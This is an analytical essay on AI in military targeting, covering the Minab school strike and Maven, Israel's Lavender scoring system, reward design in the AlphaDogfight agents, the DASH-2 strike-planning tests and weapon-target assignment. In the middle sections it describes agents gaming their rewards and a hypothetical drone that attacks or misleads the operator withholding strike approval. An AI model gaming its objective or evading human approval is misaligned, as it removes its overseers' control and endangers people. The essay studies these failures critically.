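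Not every change of use makes an attack unlawful, since a barracks that becomes an arms depot is still a military target. If one change in ten produced a school, a clinic or homes, a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old labels would include 13 such places. The real rates surely vary a lot, and a missile silo is much less likely to change use than an office block on the edge of a base.

Tests can easily miss this kind of error, just as they can miss tanks that annotators overlooked. If engineers tested a target-ranking program against MIDB, they would count the choice of the Minab school as correct. A program could score 100% on that test and still recommend 130 wrong targets in 1,000.

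Attackers have a legal duty to check targets for themselves. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. It held that the failure to verify the target was reckless, not merely negligent, because the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. That finding depends on what the commanders knew, so the warnings they are said to have bypassed matter a great deal. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but this doesn't rebut the finding, because an attack can be reckless without that intention.

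### People, records or software

Within weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the views of former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the analysts who build target lists over many years, and who had missed the changes or failed to enter them. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, gave Military Times a similar view, though he had no inside knowledge. He thought the strike almost certainly used coordinates supplied in advance, in which case no recognition system had to identify the building.

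By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

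These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The record was wrong years before anyone loaded it into Maven, so the original error was an intelligence error. Nothing public indicates that a recogniser mistook the school for something else, so the strike is not evidence about the accuracy of Maven's computer vision. Palantir may also be right that checking the data was not its job. But if planners believed that the software was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, and the software would have contributed to the strike even while working as designed.

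Maven's speed also mattered, although people decided how to use it. A planner with hours to assemble a list might open an old file and question it, but is less likely to when the list takes minutes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. The same error could have happened without AI, but probably not as part of a list of more than 1,000 targets in a day.

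### Would an automated check have caught it?

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented it. Software that compares old and new images already exists, and reviewers could have asked for it if they had noticed something odd, but nobody has established whether they did.

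Image comparison could have exposed the outdated label only if one of the images dated from when the label was still correct. Images from 2019 and 2026 would both have shown the wall, the pitch and the painted walls, so the software might have found no important change. Even with an older image, it would have detected a new wall, which would not have shown that the building was a school, because military bases build walls too. A search for the school's name or address looks more promising in this case, because the website and the business listing described the building's use. Some targeting experts want automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced a similar effort in June.

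Such a check could save a lot of work without being very accurate. Suppose it flags 90% of the 130 wrong records in the example above, and also 10% of the 870 correct ones. Analysts would have to examine 204 files. At half an hour each, that would take 102 hours instead of 500 for the whole list, so 13 people could finish in a day. They would still miss 13 wrong records, which might include places with no website, such as an abandoned barracks where a family is sheltering.

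After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many outdated records it misses. To measure that, analysts would have to recheck a sample of the targets it passed.

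## Lavender: scoring people as suspected militants

Lavender is an Israeli system that gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to intelligence officers who used it during the war there. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database.

### What +972 Magazine reported

The system became public in April 2024, when *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

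Engineers trained the system on data about known members. It learned what these people had in common, then looked for the same features in everyone else. Abraham takes examples of such features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training examples also included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants.

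In earlier wars, Israel bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built a case against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The target list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found it right 90% of the time, and the army then let officers act on its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

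Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the number kept changing with the decision threshold. On days when the army ran short of targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, and the air force then bombed the house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

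### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this in a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF say they use no AI system that identifies militants "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They describe Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about the military operatives of armed groups, not a list of people whom forces may attack. They say analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

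In the statement, the IDF also say that they assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, never by category, and don't attack if the harm would be excessive. They say that most of their munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft systems calculate where to release the others. They accuse Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals and schools and of using civilians as shields. They reject outright the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

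*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Being listed in Lavender can't be the only basis for treating someone as a target. According to the IDF, the database is regularly updated and verified, produces only intelligence that an analyst could obtain without it, and makes errors less likely.

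Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF describe what their rules require, while the officers describe what they did. The IDF's denial that they predict who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham, who obtained footage and slides, quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He stressed that people make the final decision, and he may have meant a system other than Lavender, but he was describing a prediction of who is a militant. In their longer account, the IDF deny only that the tools select targets on their own.

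*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

### What later reporting added

The most useful later evidence comes from *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scores people and said that being named in Hamas files could also raise a person's score. They dated Lavender to 2020, which corrects Abraham's statement that the army developed it for the current war.

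The investigation also found more human checking than Abraham had described. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings and other sites, took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. It cut this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

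Thorough checks would have been slow but possible. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre. If all of them had vetted the 37,000 people Lavender flagged, at five hours per person, each soldier would have worked about 617 hours, or 11 weeks of eight-hour days without a day off. At three minutes per person, they would have finished in just over six hours.

Senior commanders couldn't tell from the reports they received whether a recommendation came from an analyst or an algorithm, which is the kind of opacity Blanchard and Bruun warn about.

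In September 2026, Abraham and Szor presented *‘NAZA’* (2026), a documentary about the killing of civilians in Gaza. N1's *Dokumentarni film razotkriva tajne sustave kojima se Izrael služi u masovnom ubijanju* reports that 24 members of the Israeli military describe, among other things, AI systems for finding large numbers of possible low-ranking Hamas members, whom the air force then bombed at home at night. The film has a lot of testimony, but the Post's reporting is better independent confirmation because Abraham also wrote the original investigation.

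### What the 90% figure measured

Staff took the sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90% measures precision, not recall. The sample was large enough, since with 300 people the margin of error would be only about 3.4 percentage points either way.

It is much less clear what counted as a right answer. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and later as the share who belonged to its military wing. If the checkers accepted any affiliation, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification. They probably also relied on much of the same intelligence as Lavender, so an error in a person's file could make both Lavender's marking and the check wrong.

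A check of files could also miss what B. called the most common error. Militants often gave their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the new user's house. The score might have been right for the phone's previous owner.

Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. Both arguments deserve some weight, since angry or exhausted people make mistakes too. But nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so Lavender, like Maven for much of its history, has no human baseline for comparison.

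### Why "militant" is harder to specify than "tank"

The label "militant" is a conclusion that somebody drew from intercepted calls, informants or captured documents, and a program trained on such labels can learn the mistakes in them. An annotator can't check the label by looking at another picture, as they usually could if a truck had been labelled a tank. Some of Lavender's inputs may also have been unreliable. According to the Washington Post, an internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language systems misunderstood key slang.

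There is also no reliable list of people who are not militants. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about a paper on Lavender and the law, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. The training data consists of a few confirmed militants and a large number of people without labels, some of whom are unidentified militants.

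Suppose intelligence officers know 6,000 of a militant group's 30,000 members, or one in five, and these are a random selection. A program trained to separate the known members from everyone else would learn how likely a person is to be a known member. Someone with a 90% chance of being a member would have only an 18% chance of being a known one. Engineers can correct for this by multiplying the program's estimate by five, but only if they know how many members there are and the known ones resemble the rest.

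B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so it didn't know who they were. Lavender may therefore have learned mostly from people Israel had tracked and then searched for people it had not, which is a good reason to doubt that the two groups resembled each other. Lavender might give a low score to a junior fighter who never calls a commander and a high score to the commander's brother.

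People outside the system disagree on what the score represents. Abraham describes it as the likelihood of active membership of a military wing. Taylor Kate Woodcock, the lawyer who wrote the paper with Rehak, includes "closeness" to militant groups, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, describes a ranking by the likelihood that a person poses a threat. These descriptions differ, since a militant's wife is close to an armed group without belonging to it, and a former fighter may pose no threat. The program can measure only how much a person resembles the people in its training examples, which is a proxy for all of these.

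Civil employees make the proxy less reliable because Hamas governed Gaza, so a police officer or rescue worker could have regular contact with its members just by doing their job. If engineers label rescue workers as militants, the model learns to give them high scores. The source who had worked with the data scientists warned that this would also raise the scores of other civilians with similar communication patterns.

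The war changed what the features indicated. Frequent changes of address might help identify a militant in peacetime, but during the bombing huge numbers of families fled their homes. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. This distribution shift could raise many civilians' scores at once.

Even a correct label doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful. The test for a military objective covers objects, while a person's status depends on membership or conduct. The IDF hold that they may target any member of an organised armed group, as well as civilians who directly participate in hostilities. Under the ICRC's narrower 2009 guidance, a person counts as a member for this purpose only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, which excludes a full-time recruiter or fundraiser. Under either view, the protection of wounded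 and surrendering fighters and the rule of proportionality apply.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, says that the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. No particular score marks the point where doubt ends. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces may come to use probabilities in place of legal assessment.

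### Looking for a small group in a large population

Even with perfect labels and an agreed definition, picking out militants accurately would be hard because most people aren't militants. A hypothetical population of a million adults includes 30,000 members of an armed group. A system marks 90% of the members and 1% of everyone else, so its false-positive rate is 1%.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
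| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 98.7% of all people correctly, but its precision is 27,000 / 36,700, or about 74%. More than a quarter of the people it marks are not members. (The total of 36,700 is close to the number Lavender marked, but these are invented figures and not an estimate of its performance.)

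To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the system could mark no more than 3,000 non-members alongside the 27,000 members. That is a false-positive rate of 3,000 / 970,000, or about 0.3%. If displacement made ordinary people look more suspicious and the rate rose to 2%, precision would fall to 58%.

Checking whether the target is a man would help somewhat. If half of the 9,700 wrongly marked people were women, and the officer rejected all of those women, precision would rise from 74% to about 85%. The check would miss the remaining 4,850, who would all be civilian men.

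### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a member, C_FP the cost of a false mark and C_FN the cost of missing a member. If the system marks the person, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the mark is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Marking is better only when

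(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false mark is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.99.

Weighing these errors requires a moral and legal judgement about how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake, compared with leaving free a fighter who might kill somebody later. The law limits that judgement by requiring attackers to carry out feasible checks, even if they consider missing a militant very harmful.

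The harm from a false mark also depends on how the mark is used. In the IDF's account, a mark only directs an analyst to some files, so a false one wastes a few hours and a fairly low threshold makes sense. In B.'s account, a false mark could lead to a strike after 20 seconds of review, and a threshold that was reasonable for the first use would be far too low. The army could easily have kept such a threshold when Lavender's role changed, since Abraham's sources say it had used the system only as an auxiliary tool until two weeks into the war.

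The rule also leaves out the man's family, whom a strike on a house may kill whether or not he is a militant. If C_B is the cost of those deaths, it adds to the cost of striking in both cases, and the threshold becomes (C_FP + C_B) / (C_FP + C_FN). Once C_B is as large as C_FN, the threshold reaches 1, so even certainty that the man is a militant wouldn't justify the strike. The legal rule of proportionality works differently, but it too can forbid an attack on a correctly identified fighter.

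All of this assumes that p is well calibrated. Suppose a false mark is 99 times as bad as a miss, and the system gives everyone in a group a score of 0.99 when only 80% of them are members. The expected harm of marking each person is 0.2 × 99, or 19.8, and the expected harm of not marking them is 0.8. Marking is therefore about 25 times worse, whereas the two would be equal if 99% of the group were members. The Air Force program with 90% confidence and about 25% accuracy shows how large such a gap can be. Lavender's scores may not be probabilities at all. Rehak describes them as statistical likeness converted to a scale of 1 to 100.

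### How a demand for targets changes the objective

Noah Sylvia, a RUSI analyst, says in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that Israel ran out of targets in Gaza in the wars of 2014 and 2021, and that the military built up a bank of targets in response. According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts had produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day.

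The pressure for more targets returned within days of the October 2023 attack. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. B. described similar pressure on his unit, where people shouted "Bring us more targets."

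Under the threshold rule, an army decides how serious each error is, and that determines the number of targets. With a quota, it starts from the number and lowers the threshold until it has enough names. The army then accepts errors it would previously have considered too serious, without changing the system's weights or having to announce a new policy.

Suppose the system ranks people by score and the army marks them in batches of 10,000, starting with the highest scores.

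| Total marked | Members in the latest batch | Precision of the whole list | Highest ratio of C_FP to C_FN that justifies the latest batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 19 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 88% | 4 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 75% | 1 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 61% | 0.25 |

The last column is p / (1 − p), which assumes that everyone in a batch has the same probability. To justify the fourth batch, the army would have to consider killing a civilian by mistake only a quarter as bad as missing a militant. A large enough quota commits commanders to that judgment, though few would state it openly.

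An early check would miss this drop in accuracy. Staff who sampled the first 20,000 names would find that about 88% were members, but only 35% of the next 20,000 would be. Lavender's 90% accuracy figure has the same weakness, because the army approved the system after one sample and later lowered the threshold. The problem also grows as a war goes on, because members die or go into hiding, and filling the same quota then means going further down the list.

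Commanders can increase the number of targets without changing the score. B. said that the army sometimes defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, which produced more targets. Another officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

A quota also reduces the benefit of better technology. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the marked man and ten civilians in his house, and ten of the marked men are civilians themselves. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. If a better system identified the ten mistakes and the army cancelled those strikes, 900 civilians would die. If the army replaced them with strikes on ten real militants at home, 1,000 would die. Nearly all of the civilian deaths are of other people in the houses, and command policy decides whether to carry out strikes that will kill them.

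Ben Daniel argues that Israel couldn't have bombed Gaza on this scale without AI. His own account of the cabinet meeting gives some reason to doubt this, because Netanyahu reportedly added that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have found other ways to keep bombing. But the chief of staff's answer suggests that the army still wanted approved targets, and two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that AI let the campaign continue without interruption by refilling the target bank.

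## Dogfighting agents and strike planners: choosing what the machine maximises

An army can change what Lavender produces by moving a threshold, without retraining the system. With reinforcement learning, the main choice comes before training. The software, called an agent, acts in a simulation and receives a numerical reward based on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's weights to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the formula for that reward, and training does not select for anything the formula leaves out.

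Fighter combat is a good place to see how this works, because several developers have published their formulas.

### How the AlphaDogfight agents scored points

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s armed only with guns. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning agent, from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

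The most detailed account of the rewards comes from the runner-up, Lockheed Martin. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that an agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet. That gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. A plane lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if both planes survived for 300 seconds. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision or a near miss.

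An untrained agent flies more or less at random and hardly ever gets its opponent into the cone, so it would receive almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a hit, a technique called reward shaping. They trained three policies, which are learned rules for turning a situation into control movements, and a fourth network that selected one of them ten times a second.

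The first policy earned its reward mainly by getting behind the opponent, where the opponent can't shoot back. The formula for its position was

(θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1.

Here θ is 0 when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away. φ is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent's tail and 1 when it is in front of the opponent's nose. S rises smoothly from near 0 for small φ to near 1 for large φ. The other two policies, called shooters, had the simpler term −θ^(4/9), which ignores φ.

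| Position of the agent | First policy | Shooters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose with the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| In front of the opponent, pointing away | −1 | −1 |

The shooters' term cannot exceed 0, so a shooter scored as well nose to nose as it did behind the opponent's tail. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Only the first policy was penalised for getting too close, and only when chasing from behind, to stop it from overshooting.

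The shooters also lost points while the opponent had them in its sights. In a head-on pass both planes can aim at each other, so only the better shot gained from it. The agents had an advantage here over any real pilot, because the simulation gave them the opponent's exact position and speed.

### The head-on attack

DeMay, White and colleagues, who ran the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, attribute Heron's success mainly to accurate forward gun attacks (*AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It shot down other agents 213 times and was destroyed 16 times.

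In training, human pilots must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on. These rules prevent accidents, but they also make sense in war, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

The damage formula made such attacks attractive because a gun did the most damage at exactly 500 feet. Two planes approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover those last 500 feet in about 0.3 seconds.

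The agent was maximising what the contest scored, so this wasn't a malfunction. A close pass might be a good tactic for an uncrewed aircraft that commanders are willing to lose. Peter Singer, a specialist in military robotics, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI-piloted aircraft could be useful as sacrifices that draw fire away from human-piloted ones. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the aircraft costs and who else is nearby, but the contest's scoring didn't account for either.

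DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that the designer did not intend. They relied instead on curriculum learning, which starts agents on easy tasks and works up to the full fight. That wouldn't have solved this problem, because the omission was in the contest's scoring, and an agent trained on the score alone could have learned the same attack.

Shaping also seems to help. Lockheed tried a version of its fourth network that received rewards and penalties only for gun positions. Over 300 fights it won 91 more than it lost. Two versions that chose among the same three policies, but also had terms for aim and altitude, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. (The starting positions in training differed slightly too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.)

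Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the contest for DARPA, said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the winner might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulator. Such an advantage would disappear in a real aircraft.

### Putting the rules into a real F-16

The Washington Times (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained the simulator agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, had to train its agents to follow them because it put the agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing flight software.

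Kohler (2024) gives the official figures in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the mock dogfights in September 2023, the X-62A met a crewed F-16 nose to nose and came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board but never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. The distance was 20 times that of Heron's closest passes, but the aircraft would still have covered it in about a second if 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed.

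Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to say who won. Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force's test pilot school, said the programme wanted an agent that achieved its objectives while complying with pilots' established norms. The objective was different in 2020, when an agent could win the contest while ignoring those norms.

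The engineers added rules in stages. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so the team added one before the live flights. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes simulations in which DARPA checked whether teams of AI-controlled F-16s respected limits on where they could fire, so that they would not hit their own side. By the time of the live dogfights, the team was also training and testing agents on collision avoidance and combat training rules, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports.

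*In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (Breaking Defense, 2024) cites a DARPA video claiming that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the developers and covers a small number of flights.

### Penalties and filters

Published research shows two ways to make an agent follow a rule, both of which require someone to anticipate the unwanted behaviour. The simpler way is to penalise violations. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets penalties large enough that an agent that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary of the permitted area ends up with a negative total reward. The other way is to withhold a reward. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives the agent its final reward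 for hitting the opponent with a missile, but not for ramming it.

The designer also has to get the relative sizes of the rewards right, which is hard because a reward's total depends on how often the agent receives it as well as on its weight. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives a weight of 0.3 to the result of the fight, 0.4 to tactical advantage and 0.3 to avoiding missiles. The agent receives the result only once, as 1,000 points for a victory, or 300 after weighting, but it receives the advantage term at every step. If a good position earned 1 point per step before weighting, an agent that held one for 750 steps would also collect 300 weighted points, without shooting anyone down.

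The second method is a separate filter that overrides the agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The filter continually checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still bring the plane to safety. If the network's next command would remove that option, the filter changes the command.

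*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the real X-62A with a filter of this kind in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The pilot was human, so these flights are only indirect evidence of how the filter would perform with an AI pilot.

A filter is more reliable than a penalty because an agent trained with a penalty can still break a rule when the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty, or in situations that did not occur in training. But the filter needs accurate measurements and a good model of the aircraft.

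More recent flights tested agents with less perfect information. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. A parallel programme tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not the number of failed attempts.

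### The drone that attacked its operator

A more alarming story about rewards comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May 2023 (DefenseScoop, *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*, 2023). According to the Society's original summary, reproduced in Willison (2023), a drone in a "simulated test" had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator gave the final permission. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing.

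The test never happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* quotes him telling the Society that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and wouldn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

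A drone agent could plausibly learn to attack its own operator only under some fairly specific assumptions. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and gets one point for each site it destroys, and the operator refuses permission for four. It scores 6 if it obeys and could score 10 if it doesn't. To learn the attack, though, the agent must be able to fire at the operator in the simulation and then carry on without permission. Designers could remove this incentive by giving points only for approved strikes. The agent would then gain from anything that made approval more likely, which could include misleading the operator if it controlled what the operator saw.

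### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Better evidence comes from experiments that researchers did run. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote down a "true" reward for each of four civilian simulations: road traffic, a Covid epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then trained agents on nine slightly wrong versions of these rewards and measured how the agents did on the true ones.

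In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward was for short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, which kept the average high because the cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the new car merges and all 21 travel at 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops for good, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the proxy is higher even though the new car never finishes its journey.

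The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as agents became more capable, and in four of those five cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size. Tests on a small version of an agent may therefore miss bad behaviour that appears in a larger one. For the other four proxies, the wrong reward did little harm. The researchers chose the errors themselves, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often real projects go wrong.

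Their classification of the errors is useful for military planning too. A designer can give the right considerations the wrong weights, as when a planner counts civilian harm too lightly. The designer can measure the wrong thing, such as the number of targets destroyed instead of the military advantage gained. The measure can also cover too small an area or too short a time, for example by counting deaths from the blast but not deaths after a hospital loses power.

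### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

Strike-planning software usually chooses among options rather than flying anything, but it also needs an objective. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force tested such software near Las Vegas in an experiment called DASH-2. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* explains that the task was to match an aircraft and a weapon to a target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched human crews at work, wrote software to help them, and then compared crews with and without it.

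According to Major General Robert Claude, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One plan, for example, paired an infrared-guided weapon with a cloudy day.

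That looks like a missing consideration in the objective or its constraints. If the software doesn't account for cloud, an infrared weapon scores as well on an overcast day as on a clear one. Claude gave a similar explanation. The developers had only two weeks, and he said they had to make sure that "all the right factors are included". He expected later versions to make fewer errors.

Claude didn't say how many of the ten plans were unworkable, so it's hard to tell how much time the software saves. If half of them were unworkable and an officer needed three minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take half an hour, longer than the human team needed to write three. An officer who stopped at the first workable plan would need about two checks, or six minutes, and would still finish well ahead of the team. The advantage depends on whether the officer spots the errors, and Breaking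 Defense points out that subtle ones are harder to catch.

The Air Force said that in DASH-1, the first experiment in the series, AI made planning seven times faster and the teams using it made no more mistakes than the others. This gain in speed was much smaller than in DASH-2 but probably more useful. DASH-3 was already under way when Claude spoke in September 2025.

### Where a target's value comes from

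Operations researchers have long studied a mathematical version of this task, called weapon-target assignment. In the textbook form, the planner minimises the total value of the enemy targets that can be expected to survive:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ.

Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of that type sent against it. The product over i is the probability that the target survives them all. The planner can't use more weapons of any type than it has.

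Suppose each of two missiles has a 60% chance of destroying its target, and a rocket launcher is worth 10 and a radar 5. Aiming one missile at each leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4, or 6. Aiming both at the launcher leaves 10 × 0.16 + 5, or 6.6, so splitting them is better. But if the launcher were worth 15, splitting them would leave 8 and aiming both at the launcher would leave 7.4. Aiming both at the launcher is better when it is worth more than 2.5 times as much as the radar.

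Testers can measure the 60% by firing missiles on a range, but no test can establish that a launcher is worth 10. Staff assign such values according to the commander's priorities, or a program copies values that other staff assigned in earlier plans. The value also depends on how the target is described, and that description may be wrong. A planner using the old record for the Minab school would have given the building the value of a naval facility.

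The textbook formula has no term for civilian harm. Unless someone adds such a term, a launcher next to a clinic has the same value as one in an empty field.

### A weight on civilian harm

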